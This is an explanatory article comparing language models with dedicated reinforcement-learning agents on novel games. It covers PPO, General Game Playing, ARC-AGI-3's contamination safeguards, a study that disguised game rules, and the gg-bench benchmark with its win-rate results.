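# New games as a test of general reasoning in AI: language models compared with dedicated reinforcement-learning systems

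## What is being compared, and why use games?

In artificial intelligence (AI), general reasoning means the ability to handle unfamiliar kinds of problems. One way to test it is to give a system a game with unfamiliar rules and see how well it plays. Researchers now run such tests mostly on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from very large collections of text. A score in an unfamiliar game is hard to interpret alone, so testers compare it with the scores of other players. These may be people new to the game or dedicated reinforcement-learning systems, which have practised one game, or one narrow family of games, by trial and error and play nothing else. In gg-bench, for example, language models play newly generated games against such systems.

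### How each kind of player works

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe a playground slide game that is about the smallest to show all the parts of RL. The player, or agent, stands at the bottom and can rest or climb. Resting gives a small reward. Climbing gives none, but on the next turn the agent slides down whichever action it chooses, and receives sixteen times the reward that resting would have given on that turn. The agent's position, bottom or top, is the state of the game. Resting and climbing are the actions, and the number the agent receives after each action is the reward. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. It is usually a set of probabilities, such as a one-half chance of climbing when at the bottom.

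Training starts from some such policy and repeats a short cycle. The agent plays for a while and records what it did and what it earned. The training program then estimates, for each action, whether the rewards that followed were better or worse than the agent normally gets from that state; the difference is the action's advantage. Actions with a positive advantage become a little more likely, the others a little less, and the agent plays again. It matters how far ahead the calculation looks. An agent that counts only the next reward will stay at the bottom except when it climbs by accident, although climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much over two turns as resting twice. (The game halves all its rewards each turn to keep the total finite, which is why the figure is not eight.)

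The size of each adjustment is a practical problem, because one batch of lucky results can push a policy somewhere useless. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced what became a common remedy, proximal policy optimization or PPO. For every recorded action, PPO divides the action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. With r for that ratio and A for the advantage, training raises the average of

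min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" holds r between the two limits and ε is a small number such as 0.2. On the slide, climbing starts at a probability of 0.5. Once an update has lifted it to 0.6, r is 1.2 and the formula offers nothing for going further. Schulman and colleagues tried this on seven simulated robot-control tasks with a million timesteps of practice on each. On a scale where 0 is random action and 1 the best result, PPO averaged 0.82. Without the clipping the average was −0.39, worse than random, because one task went very badly wrong. PPO also turns up in the training of language models, where *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) takes it as the starting point. So what marks out a dedicated RL system is the narrowness of its practice, and the algorithm may be the same.

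In a two-sided game, an agent can train by self-play, meaning that it plays copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, combined self-play with search and beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human Go players, 4–1 in March 2016. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) reports that experts had thought even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away. The weakness of self-play is that an agent can adapt too closely to the opponents it trains against. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that these training opponents determine which opponents the agent learns to handle.

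A program does tree search during play, each time it chooses a move. It tries out sequences of its own moves and the opponent's replies, then picks the move that leads to the best positions. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched this way and scored the positions it reached with a formula called an evaluation function. Researchers in this tradition believed that a program must try every move, since a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, samples continuations instead of trying them all. It worked much better than exhaustive search in Go, which surprised researchers who, like Plaat, had learned the exhaustive method. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, combined search with a neural network trained by self-play. In chess it examined 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish,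 the conventional engine it played in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

A language model needs software, called a harness, to connect it to a game. The harness turns the position into text or a screenshot, passes that to the model, reads a move out of the reply and sends it to the game. Harnesses differ a good deal in what else they do. Some list the legal moves, keep notes from earlier turns or let the model write and run code. Luo and colleagues contrast Cradle, which works through screenshots, keyboard and mouse, with Orak, which connects models to twelve games through a structured interface. They also describe an experiment with the dungeon game NetHack in which supplying a library of coded skills, used in place of primitive actions, nearly tripled how far a model got without practice and cut the cost of running it by 86%.

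### Three resources

These players differ in their knowledge from earlier training, their experience of this particular game, and how much they compute for each move.

| Player | Knowledge from earlier training | Experience in this game | Computation at the moment of moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL agent trained with PPO | Usually none | Long practice, such as the million timesteps per task of Schulman and colleagues | One pass through a network, often a small one |
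| AlphaZero | None beyond the rules | Self-play in that game | Search, at 80,000 chess positions a second |
| Language model | A vast body of text, some of it about games | The current game, plus any notes the harness keeps | Anything from a short reply to long written reasoning |
| Person on a first attempt | A lifetime, including other games | The current game | Seconds or minutes of thought |

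A result is hard to interpret if one of these columns is blank. If a language model loses to an agent that has practiced for a million turns, it may reason badly, or it may only lack practice at the game. If the model wins, it may have reasoned well, or its training text may have included a strategy guide.

Computation alone can reverse a ranking. On four public game benchmarks covered by Luo and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 52.1 points when the game paused while the model thought, and 17.6 when the game kept running. Gamer, a far smaller model whose training included many hours of gameplay, averaged 33.9 with the pause and 29.5 without it. Neither model changed between the two conditions. RealtimeBench, a similar test, also found a reversal. GPT-6.1 Sol, which needs about 19 seconds for each response, beat a faster model in five of six types of game with the clock stopped, but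 fell well behind it with the clock running.

### Why games, and why new ones

Some of the reasons for using games are mundane. Games are cheap, they run fast and they keep score. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, mention a version of Super Mario Bros that could get through a couple of hundred games a second. Beginners can usually make some progress and experts a great deal more, so a single game can separate weak players from strong ones. Rules that fit in a few lines can produce play as deep as that of Go. Games also vary enormously in what they ask for, from memory and navigation to guessing what an opponent will do. (The same list of merits includes the fact that games are fun, and that there is money in them.)

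Schaul and colleagues answer "well, no" to researchers' earlier prediction that a program would need widely useful techniques to play chess well. After Deep Blue's victory, most commentators concluded that chess did not require intelligence, because search and a massive database were enough. The problem, according to Legg and Hutter, is that if somebody changed the rules of chess, Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers stepped in, whereas Kasparov would still be a formidable player.

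In the General Game Playing contest, the rules change from game to game. A timeline in the *IJCAI09 Tutorial* (2009) begins with Barney Pell's Cambridge thesis of 1993, and the first competition followed in 2005. Programmers enter a system without knowing which games it will face. When a match starts, the system receives the rules in a formal logical language and must play without human help. AAAI (2010), the association of AI researchers whose conference hosted the event, advertised "a variety of previously unseen games". The organisers set one time limit for preparation before play and another for each move. Genesereth and Björnsson (2013), in *The International General Game Playing Competition*, credit the contest with renewing interest in general approaches to game playing.

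Schaul and colleagues were less satisfied with the contest. Few teams took part, and the rule language was so clumsy that describing tic-tac-toe took two pages. Their main complaint was that the contest favoured reasoning over learning, because a program with a complete description of the game can work out what to do by reasoning alone, whereas a player without one must discover the rules by trying things.

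### What a score over many games would measure

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn the phrase into a formula for what they call universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, such as a game, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is defined so that it never exceeds 1. The formula adds up this reward over every environment with computable rules, giving simpler environments more weight. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a game that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does well in one fairly complicated environment and fails in the rest. A crude program that keeps a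 table of which action has brought the most reward, and acts at random a tenth of the time, scores higher.

The extra weight for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the wide range of environments but rejects the razor as a reason for weighting them. Schaul and colleagues defend the weighting on more practical grounds, arguing that complex games far outnumber simple ones, so together they still count for a lot, and that a general player ought to manage the easy ones anyway. A more serious problem is that no procedure can compute K exactly, so the exact score can't be computed either. The formula also ignores how much computation an agent uses, so two agents that make identical moves get identical scores even if one needs infinitely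 more computation than the other.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) tries to turn the formula into a usable test. A version by Schaul and colleagues, published the same year, uses only games. A tester draws games at random from a language for describing them, favouring those with short descriptions and quick running times, and averages the agent's results. In each game the agent has a fixed amount of computing time and decides when to stop practising. The game then resets, and the agent's score is its average reward per completed game after the reset. Rewards earned during practice do not count. The test can therefore use the same scale to score a program that reasons without practising and one that uses most of its time to learn by trial and error.

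Many games drawn this way would be trivial or impossible, but they would hardly affect the ranking, because competent agents all solve the trivial ones and fail the impossible ones. The budget does affect the ranking. Schaul and colleagues concede that a very short one leaves no room for learning to work, so whoever sets the budget partly decides which kind of agent comes out ahead. The budget also covers only time spent on the game itself and doesn't count what a system learned beforehand. This is a serious gap when one of the players is a language model trained on a large part of the internet.

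In 2019, François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, taking into account what a system knew at the start (its priors), how much experience it needed, and how different the new tasks were from those it had handled before. By this definition, if two players reach the same standard in a new game, the one that started with less knowledge and practised less is more intelligent. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, argues that developers can use unlimited priors or training data to give a system skill, and that this hides how well the system generalises. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark applies the idea to interactive games that come without instructions.

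The definition is hard to apply because there is no agreed unit for measuring what a language model carries over from its training text. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also raises the concern that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles. More varied games would help if they actually require different skills.

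### Mastering a game and learning one

Even among RL algorithms, the one that learns fastest may not play best by the end of training. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two other algorithms, including ACER, on 49 Atari games. Measured by average reward over all of training, which favours fast learners, PPO scored highest on 30 games and ACER on 18. Measured by reward over the last hundred episodes, which reflects final performance, ACER scored highest on 28 and PPO on 19.

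Carrying skill over to another game is harder still. DreamerV3, an RL system, uses a single training configuration on more than 150 tasks but learns a separate policy for each, so Luo and colleagues count it as reuse of an algorithm. In Atari experiments that they cite, trained policies could fail when the same game switched to a different mode. The difficulty of a test therefore depends on what the tester changes. A new map usually keeps the old controls and rules, while a new mode can alter the rewards or the opponents. An entirely new game changes more, but a player may still get through it using navigation habits learned elsewhere, without working out any unfamiliar rules.

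## How can a tester know that a game is new to the model?

Contamination is the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in a model's training data. A tester who keeps a game secret can be fairly sure that no model has trained on that exact game, but it is harder to rule out training on similar games. Only the developer knows what a model trained on, and nobody has settled how alike two games must be before practice at one counts as practice at the other.

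### Degrees of novelty

The smallest change a tester can make is to give the player a new level of a game it already knows. Every ARC-AGI-3 game includes this kind of change, since each has several levels and opens with an easy tutorial. Success on a later level shows that the player can apply the rules to a layout it hasn't memorised, but doesn't show whether it could have found the rules unaided.

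A tester can also change the rules or vocabulary of a known game. In the "suicide" version of Connect Four, the player who completes a line of four loses, so to play well the model must follow the stated rule over a strong habit of trying to complete lines. If only the names change, a good result suggests that the model doesn't depend on familiar words, though it may still recognise the game.

New combinations of familiar mechanics require more of the player, who has to work out how the parts affect one another. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark relies heavily on such combinations. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's report on the benchmark, says that later levels should combine ideas from earlier ones, and treats it as bad design for a game to use one mechanic and only get bigger.

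When a game has a new mechanic, the player has to discover a rule by watching what its own actions do, but much of the game is still familiar. ARC-AGI-3 relies on what psychologists call Core Knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes have an inside and an outside, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), children typically have this knowledge before the age of four. The designers leave out letters, numbers, pictures of keys or flowers, and the convention that green means go. If they also left out Core Knowledge, people would struggle as much as the machines, and there would be no human score for comparison.

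Whether a game is new depends on the player. A mechanic that appears in no published game may be familiar to a model whose developer generated thousands of practice games with a similar mechanic.

### Secret games and recent games

Testers usually protect a benchmark by keeping a test set private. ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark before ARC-AGI-3, consists of static puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues list 400 public training puzzles, 120 "semi-private" puzzles and 120 fully private ones.

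ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. ARC Prize uses the fully private games for a competition and shares them with only a few partners. The semi-private set exists because the leading commercial models run on their developers' computers, so a tester has to send the games to those companies. The published scores of these models therefore come from the semi-private set, which is less protected. ARC Prize requires each provider to agree not to retain the data, but it acknowledges that some games may still leak over time, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. Lukas Donkers, who designed some of the games, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that AI companies could simply train on the private set if it leaked.

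Smaller precautions limit hints. Each ARC-AGI-3 game has a four-character code instead of a title, because a title might give away the goal. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that testers also don't tell people or models that they are taking an ARC test.

The public games have no such protection, so a high score on them means little. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying moves people had made.

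Testers can also use a game that did not exist when the developer trained the model. Some generate new games, as in gg-bench, while others wait for new commercial releases. The date rules out an exact copy in the training data, provided the developer hasn't updated the model since, but the game's mechanics may be decades old. A generator can also keep producing the same game with superficial changes, so gg-bench checks how similar the games' code is. Once a game is public, later models can train on it.

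### When are two games too alike?

ARC-AGI-3's designers wanted every game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. Their practical test compares the length of a single program that solves two games with the combined length of two separate programs that solve one game each. If the single program is at least 50% shorter, the games are probably too similar.

Suppose the solution to each game takes 400 lines. The designers would have grounds to reject the pair if one program of 400 lines or fewer could solve both. Suppose also that 240 lines of each solution do the same job, such as finding a route around walls, while the other 160 are specific to the game. A combined program needs the shared 240 lines once and both sets of 160, for a total of 560. That is 30% shorter than the two separate solutions but still over 400 lines, so the pair passes even though the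 solutions share 60% of their code.

The threshold turns out to be very lenient. With two solutions of equal length, the saving is half the shared fraction, so a saving of 50% requires the solutions to share everything. Unequal lengths make rejection harder still. If the solutions take 300 and 500 lines, the limit is again 400. But any 400-line program that solved both games would also solve the second game alone, which means the 500-line solution was longer than it had to be. In general, with L(A) and L(B) for the lengths of the shortest separate solutions and L(A,B) for the shortest joint one,

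L(A,B) ≥ max( L(A), L(B) ) ≥ ( L(A) + L(B) ) / 2

and the pair fails only if L(A,B) is no greater than the last of these. That requires all three lengths to be equal. Real programs are rarely as short as possible, so in practice a tidy joint program may catch a few more pairs. The test removes near-duplicates, and games with a lot in common can still pass.

It has the merit of comparing solutions and ignoring appearances. Two mazes with different colours and walls would fail the check if the same route-finder solved both. It helps less with the other half of the requirement, because nobody can write solvers for every published video game, so the designers have to rely largely on their own knowledge of games.

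### Disguising the rules

Some testers use familiar games but hide which games they are. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) did this in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, using the rule language of the General Game Playing contest. They downloaded 86 games from two public collections and selected 35, including chess, checkers, Othello and many obscure ones. The language describes a position as a list of facts, such as Pac-Man being at coordinates (5,3), and rules state which new facts follow from the old ones and the players' moves. A conventional program can compute the right answer exactly, so the marking is not open to dispute.

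Four models were given the full rules of each game and four tasks. The table shows how often each model's answer was completely right, averaged over the 35 games.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the position after one move | 95.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 31.3% |
| List every legal move | 83.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.1% |
| Give the position after five stated moves from the start | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
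| Choose five legal moves and give the resulting position | 65.3% | 46.9% | 34.7% | 9.6% |

None of the tasks requires a good move, so a model can get full marks without considering who wins. This matters for the collection's suicide versions of Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and Othello, which change who wins. A version of checkers with compulsory captures does change the legal moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed all the legal moves in every position of that version, compared with 80% of positions in ordinary checkers, possibly because a compulsory capture leaves fewer moves to list.

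Świechowski and colleagues disguised the games by replacing every name in the rules except the rule language's keywords, which left the logic unchanged. They did this in three ways, so that "cell" became a numbered placeholder (term12), an unrelated everyday word (openvessel) or a random string (AoinIj6). They then repeated the five-move task.

| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
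|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Numbered placeholders | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Unrelated words | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

Świechowski and colleagues call the overall loss mild and conclude that strong models can reason without familiar words. This fits Gemini 2.5 Pro with random strings, where the nine-point drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). But GPT-OSS 120B lost about four-fifths of its correct answers under the mildest disguise and nearly all of them under the harshest. Llama's losses were not significant either, but it had few correct answers to lose. Losses also grew with longer sequences. With placeholders, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9 points below its original score after one move and 18 points below after ten.

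Unrelated words lowered accuracy the most on average, probably because their ordinary meanings interfere with the rules. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that random strings lowered it less than placeholders because placeholders such as term12 and term13 are easy to confuse. Neither effect depends on whether the model has seen the games before. Meaningful names help any reader keep track of a long set of rules, so a fall in accuracy can't be attributed to memory alone.

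Results for individual games don't settle whether Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on its memory of famous games. If it did, one might expect its scores on those games to fall most when their names were replaced. In Connect Four it stayed at 100% with both placeholders and random strings, and in checkers it rose from 65% to 90% and 95% respectively. In the obscure platformJumpers it fell from 80% to 15% with placeholders. Scores for single games vary a good deal, so any one of them is weak evidence. The model may follow the logic of Connect Four without help from the words. Or it may recognise the game under any names, because Connect Four is so well known and the disguise leaves the board and the structure of the rules intact.

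The models' mistakes are clearer evidence of prior expectations. The published version of a game called farmers omits two rules that common sense would supply. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly pointed out the omissions when asked, but when the models had to simulate the game from the rules as written, they behaved as if the missing rules were there. In two small versions of checkers, the written rules drop the white squares from the description of the position after the start, because no piece ever uses them, but the models often kept those squares. A tester who alters a familiar game can look for errors like these, where the model's answer fits the usual game better than the altered one.

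### Practice on lookalikes

A private set protects particular games, but it offers much less protection if a developer can produce an enormous number of games of the same kind. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do this for the older puzzles. A developer asks a model to invent and solve more puzzles in the same style, checks the answers with a program, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeats. The process can reach millions of puzzles. If the private puzzles come from the same distribution as the public ones, most will then closely resemble a puzzle in the training data. The model can solve them by recognising the type, with little need to adapt to anything new, even though no test puzzle has leaked.

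NVARC, the team that won the 2025 ARC Prize competition, prepared its model for unseen puzzles by training it on synthetic ones. The contest's short running time limited what the model could do during the test, so the team moved the heavy reasoning into the preparation of these puzzles, as NVIDIA describes. It also trained the model further on each test puzzle's own examples. The model was small, and it solved 24% of the fully private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This approach was legitimate, and NVARC published its methods. Chollet and colleagues describe a system without such preparation, CompressARC, a tiny network that starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, so no earlier data can have contaminated it. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the original ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% in ARC-AGI-2. The two systems differ in too many ways for the gap to measure the value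 of synthetic puzzles, but going without preparation plainly lowers performance a lot.

Commercial developers publish much less about their training, so the evidence about it is indirect. When ARC Prize (2025) tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI puzzles, the model's reasoning included the lines "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The model receives the puzzles as grids of whole numbers, and ARC Prize's prompt did not mention the benchmark or any colours. In ARC-AGI puzzles, however, 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta. Nothing about the number 6 suggests magenta, so the model must have recognised the format from its training.

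How much this proves is debatable. ARC-AGI-1 came out in 2019, and a model could have learned the colour numbering from ordinary web pages that discuss it. Recognising the format also doesn't show that a model has practised on millions of imitations. ARC Prize believes that the training data helped models with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but it could not tell whether this was deliberate or how much it helped. Testers could learn more by renumbering the colours and testing again, much as Świechowski and colleagues renamed the pieces. A large drop in the score would suggest that it had depended on recognising the format.

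The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately unlike the public ones. They use a wider range of mechanics and overlap little with the public games, so a developer who generates variations on the 25 public games will not automatically cover the private set. This difference makes it harder to interpret a comparison between public and private scores. The private games are also more difficult by design, so a model that scores lower on them may have over-prepared for the public games or may simply have been given harder ones.

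The games' shared format is still a weakness. Every game uses a grid of 64 by 64 cells, sixteen colours and at most seven kinds of action, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the benchmark's scope as tightly bounded, with deterministic mechanics and fixed goals. These features make the scoring fair and the controls simple, but they also make imitations easier to mass-produce, because a generated game's code can check whether the player has won, so a developer needs no separate answer key.

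Practice on similar games is arguably just education if it improves performance on unfamiliar problems generally. Testers don't disqualify people who have played video games for twenty years. The ARC Prize Foundation is concerned with preparation that raises the ARC-AGI-3 score and nothing else, which it calls domain-specific overfitting. To distinguish this from general improvement, a tester also needs results on other kinds of game.

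### What outsiders cannot check

The official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard is meant for systems that nobody has specially prepared for the benchmark. The foundation can enforce this for the harness because it controls the harness. It promises to discount targeted preparation in training only "to the extent possible", because no outsider can search a commercial developer's training data or learn how many lookalike games went into it. A tester who sends games to a company's servers must similarly trust the company to honor any agreement not to retain them.

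A tester can download the weights (the numbers that training produced) of a model such as GPT-OSS or Llama and run it on a private computer, so the games never leave that computer. But the weights don't include a list of the training documents, so the tester still doesn't know what the model saw earlier.

Developers sometimes say what they trained a model on. In December 2024 OpenAI disclosed that it had used 75% of the public training puzzles to train the version of o3 that ARC Prize tested. The rules allowed this, since the public puzzles are meant for training. But ARC Prize had no version of o3 trained without those puzzles for comparison, so it could not tell how much of the score was due to them.

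Otherwise, outsiders can detect prior exposure only if they can read the model's reasoning and it happens to contain a clue like Gemini's colour names. GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that carried its reasoning from one request to the next in a form that ARC Prize could not see.

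## How do language models fare against trained opponents in generated games?

A tester who can produce new games on demand has less need to keep old ones secret. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces gg-bench, a benchmark based on this idea. One language model writes the games, a dedicated RL agent practises each of them, and other language models then play against that agent with little more than the rules. This is the most direct comparison between general and specialised players. It relies on language models being able to write games that they can't play well, and the model that wrote the games did win only a little over a third of its matches.

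### Writing the games and training the agents

Verma and colleagues asked o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, to write 1,000 rulebooks for two-player, turn-based games that people could play on a text screen. They wanted games that ended quickly, had no draws, were easy to code, and let a skilled player consistently beat an unskilled one. They also told o1 to avoid anything similar to Go, Nim, tic-tac-toe or chess.

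The same model, o1, turned each rulebook into a Python program, typically about 125 lines long. The program applies moves, prints the position as text, lists the legal moves and checks whether anyone has won. Moves are numbered, so o1 also wrote a short key for each game. In Number Duel, for example, move 0 means playing the number 1. Writing all 1,000 games cost $1,162.

A PPO agent then learned each game by self-play for a million timesteps, without the rulebook as input. For the first 250,000 steps, its opponent moved at random. After that, the agent played against randomly chosen checkpoints, which are copies of itself saved every 250,000 steps. To encourage exploration, the training program replaced a share of the agent's moves with random ones. This share fell steadily from 100% to 10%. The reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

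During matches, the agent also runs a simple search. It plays 100 complete games against itself from the current position, sampling every move from its policy, and then chooses the most common first move. Verma and colleagues call this Monte Carlo tree search and say it finds the move with the most simulated wins, but the most common first move may not be the one with the most wins.

As described, the 100 simulations mostly lead the agent to the move to which the policy already gave the highest probability. Suppose the policy gives one move a probability of 70% and another 30%, and that the first leads to a win 40% of the time and the second 80%. About 70 of the simulated games begin with the first move and produce 28 wins, while about 30 begin with the second and produce 24. The agent picks the first move whether it counts games or wins, although the second is twice as likely to succeed.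 A fuller tree search would try the second move more often as its good results came in.

Filtering removed most of the 1,000 games. One filter removed games that were likely to have a huge number of possible moves, such as word games. Another removed programs that crashed when two random players made only moves that the program listed as legal. Many programs applied moves or checked for a win incorrectly, so their games never ended. To catch these, Verma and colleagues had a small model, GPT-4o-mini, play the games and dropped any that lasted more than 100 moves or an hour and a half.

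### A beatable opponent

Verma and colleagues kept a game only if they could find a player that consistently beat the agent, because losing to an agent that no player could beat would mean little. They had four checkpoints for each game, and each pair of checkpoints played six matches. In the most unequal pair, the stronger checkpoint had to win more than 80% of the matches, which means at least five of the six. The losing checkpoint became the language models' opponent.

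This left 126 games. The stronger checkpoints won 91% of their matches on average, so at most a million training steps are enough to find a policy that usually beats the chosen opponent.

Six matches, though, are weak evidence for any single game. If all four checkpoints were equally good and every match were a coin toss, a given pair would finish 5–1 or 6–0 about 22% of the time, and at least one of the six pairs would do so in about 77% of games. Some of the 126 games may therefore have passed by luck, with an opponent that was no weaker than the checkpoint that beat it. Because the losing checkpoint becomes the opponent, a language model's win rate also depends on how well an agent chosen for being weak plays. This is one of several objections to using trained agents as a yardstick.

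### A few moves of Prime Claim

In Prime Claim, one of the surviving games, the players take turns claiming the whole numbers from 1 to 25. A prime number adds its own value to the claimant's score. A composite number does too, but it also gives the opponent the sum of its factors. The higher total wins once all the numbers have gone. If the factors are the prime factors, with repeats counted, a game might begin like this:

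| Move | Effect | Score, first player to second |
|---|---|---|
| First player claims 23 | Prime, so 23 points | 23–0 |
| Second player claims 25 | 25 points, and 5 + 5 = 10 to the opponent | 33–25 |
| First player claims 19 | Prime, so 19 points | 52–25 |
| Second player claims 24 | 24 points, and 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 9 to the opponent | 61–49 |
| First player claims 17 | Prime, so 17 points | 78–49 |

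The second player has taken the largest number available each time and is losing badly. Claiming 25 improves a player's position by only 15 points after the gift, while claiming 19 improves it by the full 19. These net values are the same for both players, and somebody has to take every number, so the best move is always to claim the number with the highest net value. The first player can force a win this way, because the opening claim of 23 is worth more than anything left and each later claim is worth at least as much as the opponent's reply.

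The game has a simple solution, but a player has to do some arithmetic to find it. A model that must name a number immediately could easily choose 25.

### Results for the models of early 2025

Before each move, the harness gives the model the rulebook, the key to the moves, the current position and the list of legal moves. The model replies with a number. If the move is illegal, the harness prompts the model again. Each model played 30 matches in each of the 126 games, or 3,780 in all.

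| Model | Average win rate | 95% interval | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 7.4% | ± 2.8 | Run on local machines |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | ± 2.3 | $6 |
| GPT-4o | 8.9% | ± 2.8 | $101 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.5% | ± 3.1 | $118 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 31.1% | ± 5.7 | $258 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 32.5% | ± 5.1 | $461 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 36.3% | ± 6.0 | $2,547 |

The gap between ordinary and reasoning models is far too large to be chance, but within each group the intervals overlap so much that the order could easily change. Even o1 won only slightly more than a third of its matches, against opponents that a slightly different checkpoint of the same small program usually beats. The results include no random or human players, so it is unclear whether 7% is better than guessing, or how well a person would do after reading the rules once.

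Verma and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning is critical for success in these games. That is plausible, but their prompts exaggerate the contrast between reasoning models and ordinary ones. They told every model to reply with only the number of its move. A reasoning model can work through a position before replying, whereas an ordinary model has to choose straight away. Generated text accordingly accounted for about 81% of the cost of running reasoning models, compared with 0.05% for ordinary models. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of a model's training in reasoning with the effect of its opportunity to reason at all. Letting GPT-4o write out its working before each move would have helped to separate the two.

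Almost all of GPT-4o's failures were losses, with few draws or illegal moves, which shows that the format was not the ordinary models' problem. To show how a stronger model loses, Verma and colleagues describe o1's match in Cross Over, a game in which each side moves its pieces one or two steps along a line and wins by reaching the opponent's territory or capturing all the opposing pieces.

The game was level until o1 advanced a piece to position 6, where the agent captured it. o1 then captured an enemy piece, which evened the exchange but left its own end of the line undefended. Another of its pieces had stayed at position 0 throughout the game. The agent moved a piece past and won. Verma and colleagues attribute the loss to o1's inability to judge the long-term consequences of a trade. The moves fit that explanation, but this is a single match they chose as an illustration. They counted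 GPT-4o's failures by how matches ended, without recording why the model lost, so the count can't show how common this kind of mistake is.

### What kinds of game survived?

The filters favoured games that are easy to program. Verma and colleagues had o1 propose categories and o3-mini sort the games into them. Number games like Prime Claim rose from 20% of the collection before filtering to 37% afterwards. Combat games, in which players usually wear down each other's health points, fell from about 31% to 9%, probably because their winning and losing conditions are harder to describe and code correctly. Roughly one in four number games survived, compared with one in 25 combat games. Board games fell from 33% to 28%, card games rose from under 4% to around 14%, and pattern-building games almost vanished. The final scores therefore depend a good deal on arithmetic, more than they would have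 with o1's original thousand games.

To check whether o1 had kept writing the same game, Verma and colleagues used Dolos, a program that teachers use to detect copied code. It scores the similarity of two files from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). They compared each game with its closest match in gg-bench and found a median similarity of 0.41, compared with 0.72 for the plagiarised student programs that Dolos offers as examples. The highest score was 0.84, which Verma and colleagues attributed to shared helper functions.

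These scores suggest that o1 did not simply copy its own code. They are weaker evidence on whether the games require different skills, because Dolos compares the games' code, while ARC-AGI-3's designers compare the programs that solve their games. The check also compares the games only with one another, not with games that people already play.

Some of the generated games are old. In Light Out Duel, players take turns switching off one light or two adjacent lights in a row of seven, and whoever switches off the last light wins. Mathematicians have long known this game as Kayles. The first player wins by switching off the middle light and then copying every move on the other side. In Reach 27, players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever lands exactly on 27 wins. The first player wins by starting with 7 and then answering each move with the number that brings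 the pair to 10, so that the total reaches 17 and then 27. This is a close relative of Nim, one of the games that o1 was supposed to avoid. Either strategy could have appeared in a model's training text. Verma and colleagues leave to future work a fuller study of originality and of whether models do worse in more original games.

A model may also lose by obeying rules in the rulebook that the game's program doesn't apply. Verma and colleagues checked ten of the 126 games, chosen at random, by reading the code and playing them. All ten were correct, apart from one limitation. Divide and Conquer, in which players divide a shared number by its prime factors, uses a fixed list of primes up to 50 and could fail if the starting number were very large. (The key to the moves that the language model receives mentions this list.) Ten correct games out of ten is encouraging, but the result would not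 be surprising even if a fifth of the collection were faulty.

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check every game. One model writes the program, then a model from a different family writes its own version from the same specification without seeing the first. The researchers run both programs with the same random seeds and the same way of choosing moves, and reject the game if any outcome differs. This can still miss an error if both models misread the specification in the same way, but it doesn't require people to play hundreds of games.

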